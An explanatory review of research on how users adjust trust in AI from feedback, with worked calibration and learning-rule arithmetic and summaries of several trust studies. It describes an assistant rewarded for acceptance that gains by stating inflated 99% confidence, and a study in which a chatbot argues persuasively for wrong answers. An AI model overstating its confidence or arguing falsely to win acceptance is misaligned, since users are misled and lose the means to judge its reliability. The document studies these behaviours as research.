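# How users adjust their trust in AI from feedback, and whether AI systems can learn their confidence from users

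## Trust, reliance, confidence and feedback

People change how much they rely on an AI system as they use it, especially when they find out whether its answers were right. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers study this learning, in work that grew out of older research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. More recently, machine learning researchers have studied systems that adjust their stated confidence by learning from what users do with the answers. Both kinds of learning can happen in the same conversation, and both easily go wrong when nobody notices that an answer was false.

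An AI assistant might tell a user, with 90% confidence, that a tax form is due two weeks before its real deadline. If the user then reads the real deadline on the form, they learn that a "90%" answer was wrong, so they have a reason to treat the next one with more care and can report the mistake. If they instead file by the earlier date and hear nothing from the tax office, they go on believing that the assistant was right. They then have no reason to be more careful and don't know there is a mistake to report, and they might well press the thumbs-up button.

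### Trust and reliance

Trust here means the user's belief that the AI will be right or helpful. Researchers ask people about it or infer it from their choices. Reliance is whether the user follows, checks or rejects the output. The usual form of this distinction comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and in machines. Lee and See found that some writers defined trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to be vulnerable, and others as the state of being at risk. To sort out these definitions, they borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior. In that model, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior.

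Strictly speaking, trust in their account is based on beliefs but is not itself a belief. The beliefs are the useful part for studying learning, because outcomes can prove them wrong.

People's trust in a system often doesn't match their reliance on it. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, add that someone may have little trust in a system but have to use it anyway. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, defining trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability and reliance as acting on the advice. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

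People can rely on automation too much or too little, failures for which Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse. Trust that exceeds a system's capability (overtrust) leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it (distrust) leads to disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

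Trust can be at the right level on average and still be too coarse. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and "specificity" for whether it attaches to particular functions and moments or to the whole system. The tax user, for example, would be better off trusting the assistant's arithmetic more than its memory for deadlines.

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) splits it into these two behaviors, which matters because a single percentage can hide a user's failure to catch errors. A user who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 75% of the time relies appropriately on 75% of the answers but catches no errors. Separate percentages show that this user followed 100% of the right answers and rejected 0% of the wrong ones.

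A stricter test also takes into account the user's answer before seeing the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies cases in which the user and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right. If the user had the correct deadline in mind and the AI gave a wrong one, keeping the original answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. If the user was wrong and the AI was right, switching is correct AI reliance and keeping the original answer is incorrect self-reliance. Cases of initial agreement are excluded because nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect.

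Researchers have not settled on one test. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten check only whether the user's final decision followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Another ten use the stricter test, which also takes the user's initial answer into account, and the remaining two ask whether the AI's influence on the user did good or harm. All of these tests need a correct answer for comparison. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer, and the term is much harder to apply in those cases.

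### Stated confidence and calibration

Stated confidence is the probability of being right that the AI shows the user, as a number or in words. Calibration is the match between that number and the share of answers that turn out right. (Lee and See use the same word for the match between a person's trust and a machine's capability, which is a different thing.) Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence $p$:

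$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Guo and colleagues wrote about the probabilities that an image or text classifier computes internally, but the same test works for a percentage that an assistant prints in a chat.

Suppose someone collects 400 answers from the tax assistant and checks them all. The numbers are invented.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
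|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points too high |
| 60% | 300 | 204 | 68% | 8 points too low |

At 90% the assistant is overconfident by 20 points. At 60% it is underconfident by 8. The usual way to turn such a table into one number is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Naeini and colleagues proposed in 2015 and which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) still presents as a widely used measure:

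$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, and the $M$ bins $B_m$ group answers with similar stated confidence. Within each bin, $\text{acc}$ is the share of right answers and $\text{conf}$ is the average stated confidence. With the two bins above:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{100}{400}\times 0.20 + \frac{300}{400}\times 0.08 = 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11$$

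So the stated confidence differs from accuracy by 11 points on average. The larger bin contributes more than half of the error, even though its gap is smaller.

The ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins, a weakness that *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) discusses. If all 400 answers go into a single bin, the average confidence is 67.5% and 68.5% of the answers are right, so the ECE falls to 1 point because the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. The same paper notes that a single wildly wrong prediction may barely change the score. In the example, one more wrong answer at 90% confidence would raise the ECE from 11 to 11.25 points, whether the mistake concerned a trivial date or led to a fine for the user. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues describe the maximum calibration error, which takes the error in the worst bin instead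 of the average and would be 20 points here.

A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that confidence scores are useful. An assistant that gave all 400 answers a confidence of 68.5% would have an ECE of zero, but its scores wouldn't help users decide which answers to check.

Calibration describes a set of answers, so it is hard for an individual user to judge. A perfectly calibrated assistant is still wrong on one in ten of its "90%" answers, so the mistaken deadline proves little by itself. It is some evidence of overconfidence, because an error is three times as likely if the true accuracy of those answers is 70% (30 errors in 100) as it is if the true accuracy is 90% (10 in 100). A user needs to see a fair number of outcomes to tell the two apart.

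### Feedback to the user and feedback to the system

Outcome feedback is information the user receives about whether the AI's answer was right, such as the printed deadline on the tax form or a crash when the user runs the suggested code. User feedback goes from the user to the system as a correction, a rating, an acceptance or a rejection. A person can give user feedback without having received outcome feedback, as the second tax user does by pressing thumbs-up.

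Corrections are the most informative feedback about whether an answer was right. A user who writes "No, the deadline is the 30th" is claiming that the answer was wrong and giving a replacement that somebody could check. The value of a correction depends on the user's knowledge, since people also "correct" answers that were right. The absence of a correction is much weaker evidence about whether an answer was right, because users cannot correct errors they have not noticed.

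A rating applies to the whole response, so it reflects clarity, tone and length as well as accuracy, and a thumbs-down seldom comes with a reason. A user who rates an answer immediately does so before seeing any outcome, so the rating can at best show how correct the answer seemed.

Acceptances are the most common kind of feedback and the hardest to interpret. The user may have checked the answer, taken the "90%" at face value, or not cared. How informative an acceptance is depends on how well the user tells right answers from wrong ones. In the example of 100 answers given at 90% confidence, 70 are right. A user who cannot tell the difference might accept 90% of each kind, which is 63 right answers and 27 wrong ones. Of those 90 accepted answers, 70% are right, the same rate as in the whole set, so the acceptances add no information. A user who checks might accept the same 63 right answers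 but only 3 wrong ones, so about 95% of the accepted answers are right.

The two users look fairly similar in the system's records, with one accepting 90 answers and the other 66. These totals do not show which user was checking the answers. Raees and Papangelis object for the same reason to studies that count only how often people agree with an AI, since the count does not show whether the agreement was warranted.

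### Reinforcement learning and the update rule

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a system learns through trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018, 2nd ed.), a standard textbook, defines the state as whatever information the learner has about its situation. The learner takes an action and receives a single number as its reward. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over several actions.

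For an assistant that learns what confidence to report, the state would include the question and perhaps some history with the user. The action would be an answer with a confidence level, such as 90%. The reward could come from an answer key or from the thumbs-up button, and what the system learns depends on which is used.

The learner's objective is total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 (the book says "discount rate") sets how much less:

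$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Suppose an assistant receives a reward of 1 for each answer the user accepts. If it states 99% confidence, the user accepts today's answer but then loses trust and rejects the next two, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0. If it states 70%, the user rejects today's answer but accepts the next two, so the rewards are 0, 1, 1. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, stating 70% is worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, compared with 1 for stating 99%. With $\gamma = 0.5$, stating 70% is worth only 0.75, so stating 99% gives the higher total.

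Sutton and Barto use the term contextual bandit only for the simpler problem in which an action affects just the immediate reward. Many questions about stated confidence don't fit this description once the user is learning too, even if they seem to involve only one question, one answer and one reward. The confidence stated today changes how the same person interprets the confidence stated tomorrow.

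Much of the book's machinery comes down to one line of arithmetic:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (target − old estimate)

The difference in the brackets is the prediction error, or what happened minus what the learner expected. The learner changes its estimate by a fraction of that error, called the step size or learning rate. Researchers have fitted the same rule to people's learning, so the learner here can be the tax user. The user starts by taking "90%" at face value, has a learning rate of 0.2, and sees three outcomes, each scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

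| Outcome | Old estimate | Prediction error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (0) | 0.900 | −0.900 | 0.720 |
| Right (1) | 0.720 | +0.280 | 0.776 |
| Wrong (0) | 0.776 | −0.776 | 0.621 |

The first error lowers trust by 18 points, and the right answer that follows raises it by fewer than 6. This is because the rule adjusts trust in proportion to surprise, and someone who expects success is more surprised by failure. The rule contains no special penalty for mistakes.

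The user who never learns of the error has no target to put into the formula, so the estimate stays at 0.9. If that user assumes the deadline was right because nothing bad happened, the target becomes 1 and the estimate rises to 0.92, so the wrong answer has increased the user's trust.

Sutton and Barto discuss two choices of step size. With a step of 1/n at the nth outcome, the estimate is the plain average of all outcomes so far (0, then 0.5, then 0.33 in the example), and the starting belief no longer affects the estimate after the first outcome. A constant step gives recent outcomes more weight. In the table, the last outcome counts for 20% of the final estimate, the one before it for 16%, the first for 12.8%, and the user's starting belief for the remaining 51.2%.

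With a constant learning rate, a user's estimate never settles completely. If the "90%" answers are right 70% of the time, a rate of 0.2 shrinks the average gap between the estimate and the true accuracy from 20 points to about 2 after ten outcomes, but a single user's estimate will keep swinging by about 15 points either way. A rate of 0.05 would roughly halve the swings but leave a gap of about 12 points after ten outcomes. Sutton and Barto nonetheless recommend a constant rate when the quantity being estimated changes over time, as an assistant's accuracy may if its developer replaces the underlying model every few months.

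## How users learn to reinterpret an AI's stated confidence

A user who keeps only one running estimate of an assistant's accuracy cannot treat its "90%" differently from its "60%". To do that, the user has to learn how often the assistant is right at each level of confidence it states. If people learn this from outcome feedback, an overconfident assistant does less damage than its calibration error suggests, because regular users come to discount its claims. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can do this and fitted a model of how their interpretation of stated confidence changes from one answer to the next.

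### Fifty answers from a miscalibrated AI

Li and Steyvers recruited 200 people online and gave each 50 trials. On each trial, the participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most numerous and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. Each correct judgment earned one cent. The dots were a cover story. Every colour had the same number, so looking harder did not help. Participants could do better than guessing only by learning how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy.

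The AI was a simulation that was right on half of the trials, so a participant who always answered "right" would score about 50%. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned participants to four versions of it, which differed only in the confidence it stated for its right and wrong answers. The table gives the median confidence for each kind of answer and participants' accuracy in the first and last ten trials.

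| Version of the AI | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned in all four conditions, and by the end they did no worse with the overconfident AI than with the standard one. In the reversed condition they started below chance, because anyone who follows the AI's confidence in that condition is wrong more often than right.

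Li and Steyvers also report the hit rate (the share of right answers that participants called right) and the false-alarm rate (the share of wrong answers that they called right). With the standard AI, the hit rate rose from 72% to 90% and the false-alarm rate fell from 48% to 18%. With the overconfident AI, the false-alarm rate fell from 62% at first to 19% by the last ten trials, when the hit rate was 92%. The early accuracy of 55% implies that the hit rate started at about 72%, so most of the improvement came from learning to reject wrong answers. In the reversed condition, the hit rate rose from 51% to 73% and the false-alarm rate fell from 68% to 35%.

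The reversed condition's average of 69% includes many participants who did not learn. Li and Steyvers counted anyone who scored 60% or less over the last 20 trials as a non-learner, and 44% of participants in that condition were non-learners, compared with under 15% in each of the other conditions. So most people can learn that an AI is overconfident or underconfident, but many cannot learn, at least in 50 trials, that it is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is higher.

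### How far the result reaches

The task was easier because the confidence scores separated right from wrong answers so well. An ideal observer who knew how the scores were distributed would have correctly judged whether an answer was right 97% of the time. In the overconfident condition, the published distributions imply that answers stated at 70% confidence were right about 26% of the time, while those stated at 80% were right about 95% of the time. Participants in that condition therefore only needed to learn a single cut-off between 70% and 80%, rather than how accuracy varied across the whole confidence scale.

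The tax assistant in the earlier example was right on 70% of its "90%" answers and 68% of its "60%" answers. A user would need thousands of outcomes to detect that difference, and would gain almost nothing from knowing it. Users can learn to correct for stated confidence that is too high or too low only if it still separates more reliable answers from less reliable ones.

The overconfident condition also didn't require participants to learn that "90%" meant 70%, which is the case that matters most for such an assistant. The simulated AI overstated its confidence on average, but its errors clustered around 50% confidence, and its "90%" answers were almost never wrong. Participants therefore learned to distrust middling confidence.

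Participants also saw many errors, about 25 each. A user of an assistant that is right 90% of the time would see about five in the same number of answers, and would presumably need longer to learn from them.

The study deliberately used a task participants could not solve themselves, so they had only the AI's stated confidence to judge each answer by. Someone asking about a tax deadline often has a rough idea of the answer, which might help them catch errors without waiting for outcomes, or might lead them to blame the AI for disagreeing with a mistaken belief. Li and Steyvers list participants' lack of an independent judgment as a limitation. They also point out that everyone took part in a single session (the median was nine minutes), so nobody knows whether participants would still interpret the AI's confidence the same way the next day or on another task. Participants also received feedback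 after every answer, which this kind of learning requires.

### Baseline trust and confidence sensitivity

To describe how participants learned, Li and Steyvers used a model with two quantities per person. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of being right. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, 90% has about 2.2, and 10% has about −2.2. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $v$ is the accuracy that the user perceives behind it, the model assumes a straight line on this scale:

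$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \cdot \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The intercept $b$ is baseline trust. It sets the user's belief in an answer stated at 50% confidence, where the last term is zero. The slope $w$ is confidence sensitivity, or how much the user's belief changes with the stated confidence. Someone who takes every percentage at face value has $b = 0$ and $w = 1$. Someone who ignores the percentages has $w = 0$, and someone who believes an answer less when the stated confidence is higher has a negative $w$.

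Li and Steyvers estimate that people began with an average $b$ of 0.60 and an average $w$ of 0.69. With those values, a new user reads "90%" as 89%, but "50%" as 65% and "10%" as 29%. When the AI is unsure, people seem at first to have more confidence in its answer than it states. $w$ varied widely between people (with a standard deviation of 1.8), so some probably started with no faith in the percentages at all.

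After each outcome, the model computes a prediction error $\delta = g - v$, where $g$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both quantities then change by a fraction of that error:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b\,\delta \qquad\qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w\,\delta\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Each person has four learning rates, because $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ can each take one value after right answers and another after wrong ones.

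Suppose a new user with $b = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$ sees a wrong answer stated with 90% confidence. The learning rates for errors in the overconfident condition were 0.46 for $b$ and 0.05 for $w$.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived log-odds at 90% | 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 | 2.12, or 0.89 as a probability |
| Prediction error | 0 − 0.89 | −0.89 |
| New baseline trust | 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 | 0.19 |
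| New confidence sensitivity | 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.20 | 0.59 |
| New perceived log-odds at 90% | 0.19 + 0.59 × 2.20 | 1.49, or 0.82 as a probability |

Perceived accuracy at 90% falls by about 7 points. At 50%, where the AI has made no mistake, it falls by 10 points, from 65% to 55%. The error has mostly lowered baseline trust, which applies at every level of confidence. If the two rates were swapped, the same mistake would cut perceived accuracy at 90% to about 52% and leave it at 64% for answers stated at 50%. So the learning rates determine whether the user concludes "this AI is worse than I thought" or "its high confidence means nothing". (The example also stretches the fitted rates beyond the data. In the overconfident condition, only about one wrong answer in 4,000 would have come with a displayed confidence of 90% or more.)

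Over the 50 trials, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Confidence sensitivity rose from around 0.5 to between 2.7 and 2.9 in every condition except the reversed one, where it fell from 0.59 to −1.2.

Li and Steyvers interpret the change in $b$ as learned skepticism toward the overconfident AI and learned trust in the underconfident one. However, $b$ and $w$ are hard to interpret separately. A user thinks the AI is more likely right than wrong when its stated confidence is above a cut-off, which is $-b/w$ on the log-odds scale. With the overconfident AI, the average values put the cut-off near 30% at the start and near 66% at the end. Those participants changed their interpretation substantially, covering most of the distance to the best cut-off of about 73%. With the underconfident AI, the cut-off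 was somewhere between 20% and 30% at the start and just under 30% at the end. Those participants started with roughly the right cut-off and learned to apply it more consistently.

The model doesn't fully separate how consistently people respond from what they believe either. Participants never stated a probability, and the model assumes that someone who perceives an accuracy of 80% will press "right" on 80% of such trials. A person who always picks the likelier option will therefore look more certain than they are, and some of the rise in $w$ could come from more consistent responses. The model correctly predicted 75% of participants' choices, compared with 50% for guessing, but Li and Steyvers report no comparison with a rival model.

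### The Rescorla–Wagner rule and TD(0)

The update is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 to explain how animals learn that one event predicts another. In their account, all the cues present on a trial, such as a light and a tone, jointly predict an outcome, such as a shock or food, and share a single prediction error. A cue therefore gains strength only if the outcome is still surprising given the other cues. Similarly, baseline trust and confidence sensitivity share one error, so correcting part of it by adjusting one leaves less error to adjust the other on later trials.

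Li and Steyvers state that this rule is equivalent to TD(0), the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, which is a central method in reinforcement learning. TD(0) uses this error:

$$\delta = R + \gamma V(\text{next state}) - V(\text{current state})$$

$V$ is the reward the learner expects from a state onward, $R$ is the reward just received, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the dot experiment, a trial ends with the feedback, so there is no next state and the middle term drops out. $R$ becomes the outcome $g$, $V$ of the current state becomes the perceived accuracy $v$, and the error is $g - v$, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

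The equivalence depends on that term being missing. Suppose the assistant gives the tax user a deadline on Monday, a colleague looks doubtful on Tuesday, and the tax office settles the matter a month later. A TD(0) learner revises its view of Monday's answer on Tuesday, because the drop in expectation is itself a prediction error, while a Rescorla–Wagner learner waits for the tax office's answer. An experiment with immediate feedback can't distinguish the two, so the results support learning from prediction errors in general, but not temporal-difference learning in particular.

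A smaller qualification concerns the shape of the update. Li and Steyvers chose it to reduce the cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty for probability forecasts:

$$L = -\,g\log v - (1-g)\log(1-v)$$

The slope of this loss with respect to $b$ is $v - g$, so a step downhill changes $b$ by a multiple of $g - v$. Logistic regression uses the same update when it is trained one example at a time. Squared error would multiply the step by an extra factor of $v(1-v)$, which is about 0.1 when the user perceives an accuracy of 89%. The user would then learn about ten times more slowly from the errors that surprised them most, which seems unrealistic.

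### Unequal learning rates

The fitted learning rates differ between right and wrong answers, and the differences flip between conditions.

| Version of the AI | $b$, after right answers | $b$, after errors | $w$, after right answers | $w$, after errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Underconfident | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

Li and Steyvers conclude that people prioritize the most informative feedback. They argue that a confident mistake is the most informative event when the AI is overconfident, so baseline trust changes faster after errors. When the AI is underconfident, baseline trust changes faster after correct answers. In the standard and reversed conditions, where both outcomes were about equally informative, it changed at more similar rates after errors and correct answers.

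That reading has two problems. Confident mistakes hardly ever happened in the overconfident condition, so participants cannot have learned much from them. Also, the two very low learning rates for $w$ are for answers whose stated confidence centred on 50% (the overconfident AI's errors and the underconfident AI's correct answers). At 50% the log-odds are zero, so the formula leaves $w$ unchanged whatever the learning rate is. We can therefore learn relatively little from the data about how readily people revise $w$ after such answers, and the low rates may be mostly a result of the experiment's design.

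The model assumes that each person's learning rates stay constant for all 50 trials, which is also hard to reconcile with random assignment. The four groups were alike at the start, and none of them knew which version of the AI they had. If one group really learned from errors about three times as fast as another (0.46 against 0.14), the difference must have developed during the session. People might adjust their learning rates quickly as they discover what kind of AI they face. Alternatively, the true learning process might have a different form, which the model may only be able to approximate with unequal rates.

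The second possibility has precedent. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, studied tasks in which people repeatedly choose between two options that pay off at different rates. They simulated learners with equal learning rates and a habit of repeating earlier choices. A model fitted without a term for the habit wrongly estimated unequal learning rates. In their web experiment, with 143 people in each of two versions of the task, the apparent asymmetry disappeared once the model allowed for repetition. They also reanalysed two published datasets with reported asymmetries and confirmed the asymmetry in only one.

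The model in *Learning to Trust* has no term for repetition. How much this matters is unclear, because the dot task differs from the tasks Sugawara and Katahira examined. In the dot task, the stated confidence changes on every trial, and participants learn whether the AI was right whichever button they press. But a habit of pressing "right" could still distort the rates in the same way.

In the reversed condition, learners had much higher learning rates for $w$ than non-learners, 0.14 against 0.04 after right answers and 0.50 against 0.015 after errors. This difference is close to true by definition, since the groups were defined by whether people had learned. The two groups' similar rates for $b$ are more informative, because they suggest that non-learners did respond to feedback about the AI in general. Non-learners' average confidence sensitivity started clearly positive and fell to 0.01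 by trial 50. They had apparently stopped using the percentages without trying to interpret them in reverse.

If the asymmetry is real, it affects where trust ends up as well as how fast it moves. Take an AI that is right with probability $p$ at some level of confidence, and a user who learns at rate $\alpha_{+}$ from right answers and $\alpha_{-}$ from errors. Trust stops drifting when the expected rise equals the expected fall:

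$$p\,\alpha_{+}(1-v) = (1-p)\,\alpha_{-}\,v \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{p\,\alpha_{+}}{p\,\alpha_{+} + (1-p)\,\alpha_{-}}$$

With the learning rates for $b$ from the overconfident condition (0.29 for successes and 0.46 for errors), a user's confidence would settle at about 39% for answers that are right half the time. A user who learns more from errors than from successes will keep underrating the AI, even with more experience.

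### Trust as a tally of successes and failures

Models of trust in robots also lead to the same formula. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) describes a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. Its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, act as running tallies of good and bad experiences (this $\alpha$ is not a learning rate). The predicted level of trust is the mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A success adds $w^s$ to $\alpha$ and a failure adds $w^f$ to $\beta$, and both weights vary from person to person.

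Suppose a user starts with tallies of 9 and 1, so that trust is 0.9, and a failure counts for 2. One failure gives 9/12, and trust falls to 0.75. Much later the same user may have tallies of 90 and 10. Trust is again 0.9, but now a failure gives 90/102, or 0.88. Written as a prediction-error rule, the model has a learning rate for failures of

$$\frac{w^f}{\alpha + \beta + w^f}$$

which shrinks as experience accumulates. This is the main difference from Li and Steyvers, whose learning rates stay constant, so that the hundredth error can shake trust as much as the first. A shrinking rate suits a robot whose reliability stays the same, as Guo and Yang assume.

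After many interactions with a robot of reliability $r$, trust in this model converges to

$$\frac{r\,w^s}{r\,w^s + (1-r)\,w^f}$$

which has the same form as the resting point above. Using weights of 20 for successes and 50 for failures, which Guo and Yang plot as an illustration, a robot that is right 90% of the time would end up with trust of 0.78, and one that is right 70% of the time with 0.48. Trust in their data is a self-report on a scale from 0 to 1 and needn't be a probability estimate, so these numbers don't prove that people underrate the robot. They do show that unequal weights widen the difference in trust between a good robot and a mediocre one.

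Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in their images. The drones' threat detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. For most participants, failures lowered trust more than successes raised it. The model received each person's first ten reports and one in every ten after that, and its predictions of the rest were off by about 0.07 (root mean square error). Two older models, simplified to use the same information, were off by 0.10 and 0.14. The error rose to 0.085 when the model received a report only every 25 trials, so its accuracy depends partly on regularly asking people how much they trust the drones.

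Guo and Yang's model didn't fit everyone. They sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the drones' performance and then settled; "oscillators", whose trust kept rising and falling; and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low however well the drones performed. Four people reported almost no trust throughout.

The Beta model ignores the robot's stated confidence. Its only input is whether the robot succeeded, so a mistake made at 90% confidence counts the same as one made at 55%. The model could keep a separate pair of tallies for each confidence level, but then the user would learn nothing about "80%" from what happened at "90%". Li and Steyvers' model uses a straight line to generalize across confidence levels. The Beta model is, however, easier to extend to other sources of information. *TIP* (2023), for instance, applies it to teams and lets people update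 their trust in a robot from what teammates report, assuming the teammates are honest.

### Belief reports that do not move

Both models assume that every outcome changes the user's trust at least a little. An experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) casts doubt on that. In it, 240 people each completed ten trials of each of three tasks: grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images. On each trial, they saw an answer from a simulated AI, chose whether to use it or to act on their own, found out whether the AI was right, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future.

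On average, participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies. The benchmark was a Beta tally like Guo and Yang's, except that it counted successes and failures equally. Beliefs also carried over between tasks, although the AI's accuracy differed from task to task. A participant whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher.

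*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same 7,200 trials and found that 67.3% of the belief reports did not change after feedback, and that 76.4% changed by less than five points. The Bayesian benchmark predicts no change on only about 5% of trials. "Half the Bayesian rate" is therefore an average of many reports that did not change and a minority that changed a good deal. Among the reports that did change, the slope against the Bayesian benchmark was 0.95, close to full updating. The paper acknowledges that this slope somewhat overstates how well people update, because it leaves out every trial on which someone should have changed their report and didn't.

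Participants were more likely to change their report the further the outcome was from their current belief, so surprise seems to prompt changes. When they did change it, they moved it by roughly 19% of the gap, much like a learning rate of 0.2. Changes were slightly more common in the first three trials of a task (about 37% of reports) than later (29% to 33%), which fits a shrinking learning rate, although fatigue could produce the same pattern.

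The reanalysis then compared 13 models, each of which generates a full path of beliefs over ten trials, using 656 such paths. A model in which beliefs never change fitted best for 35.5% of the paths. Prediction-error learning with separate learning rates for good and bad news came second, at 26.1%. The plain Rescorla–Wagner rule, which has one learning rate, fitted best for only 4.3%, and standard Bayesian updating for 0.9%.

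These shares are rough because there were only ten trials and the scoring method penalizes extra parameters, which favors the no-change model because it has none. When Biswas and colleagues simulated data from each model, they correctly identified the source 60% of the time for the no-change model and 40% of the time for the model with separate rates. Still, the no-change pattern is partly a trait of the person. Of the 240 participants, 42 showed it in all three tasks and 125 in none. Participants who never changed their beliefs saw outcomes just as surprising as those the others saw. Their beliefs ended up about 30 points from the AI's actual accuracy on average, compared with 21 points for the others, so being right from the start doesn't explain why they never changed.

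A participant who keeps reporting 80 may still have learned something, since they may be rounding to the nearest ten, not bothering to move a slider for a small change, or tired of being asked. Small unreported changes could add up and affect later choices. Li and Steyvers measured choices, and their participants did learn, improving by 24 to 32 points in the three conditions where higher confidence went with higher accuracy.

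*The Belief Update Gate* does cast doubt on the claim that this learning happens a little on every trial. Someone who ignores two outcomes in three and makes a large adjustment after the third could produce much the same average curve as someone who adjusts steadily. With steady updating, the tax user would become a bit more careful each time they discovered a wrong deadline, but if updating depends on surprise, several mildly disappointing answers might change nothing until one was bad enough to notice. To tell the two patterns apart, researchers would need to collect choices and belief reports from the same people, at several levels of stated confidence, over many more than ten trials.

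## Experiments with and without feedback on whether the AI was right

The people who learned to reinterpret an AI's confidence over 50 trials found out after every answer whether the AI had been right, but users of chat assistants often don't get this feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on how much the feedback matters, including some participants whose advisor was wrong every time.

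### Five conversations with a truthful or a lying advisor

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and people got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" chatbot always argued for the correct answer, an "unhelpful" one never did, and a "mixed" one did so twice. All three agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always disagreed, and the main measure was how often people switched to its answer.

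Experiments 1 (123 undergraduates) and 2 (128 undergraduates) used the same procedure, except that only participants in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after each conversation. In both, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 undergraduates to receive feedback or not. Its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so anyone who switched gave up a right answer. Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint naming an answer instead of having a conversation.

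The table gives the share of participants who switched to the advisor's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Advisor's record so far | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, conversation | 4 of 4 right | 95% | 90% |
| 1 and 2, conversation | 2 of 4 right | 80% | 88% |
| 1 and 2, conversation | 0 of 4 right | 61% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | 4 of 4 right | 67% | 38% |
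| 3, conversation | 0 of 4 right | 21% | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | 4 of 4 right | 25% | 19% |
| 3, one-line hint | 0 of 4 right | 6% | 16% |

People who got feedback followed the helpful advisor far more often than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the advisor's record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 3, people without feedback followed the unhelpful advisor more often, 48% to 38%, but a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = .35). The helpful advisor's true advantage without feedback could be as large as perhaps 12 points, still much less than the 46 points it had with feedback.

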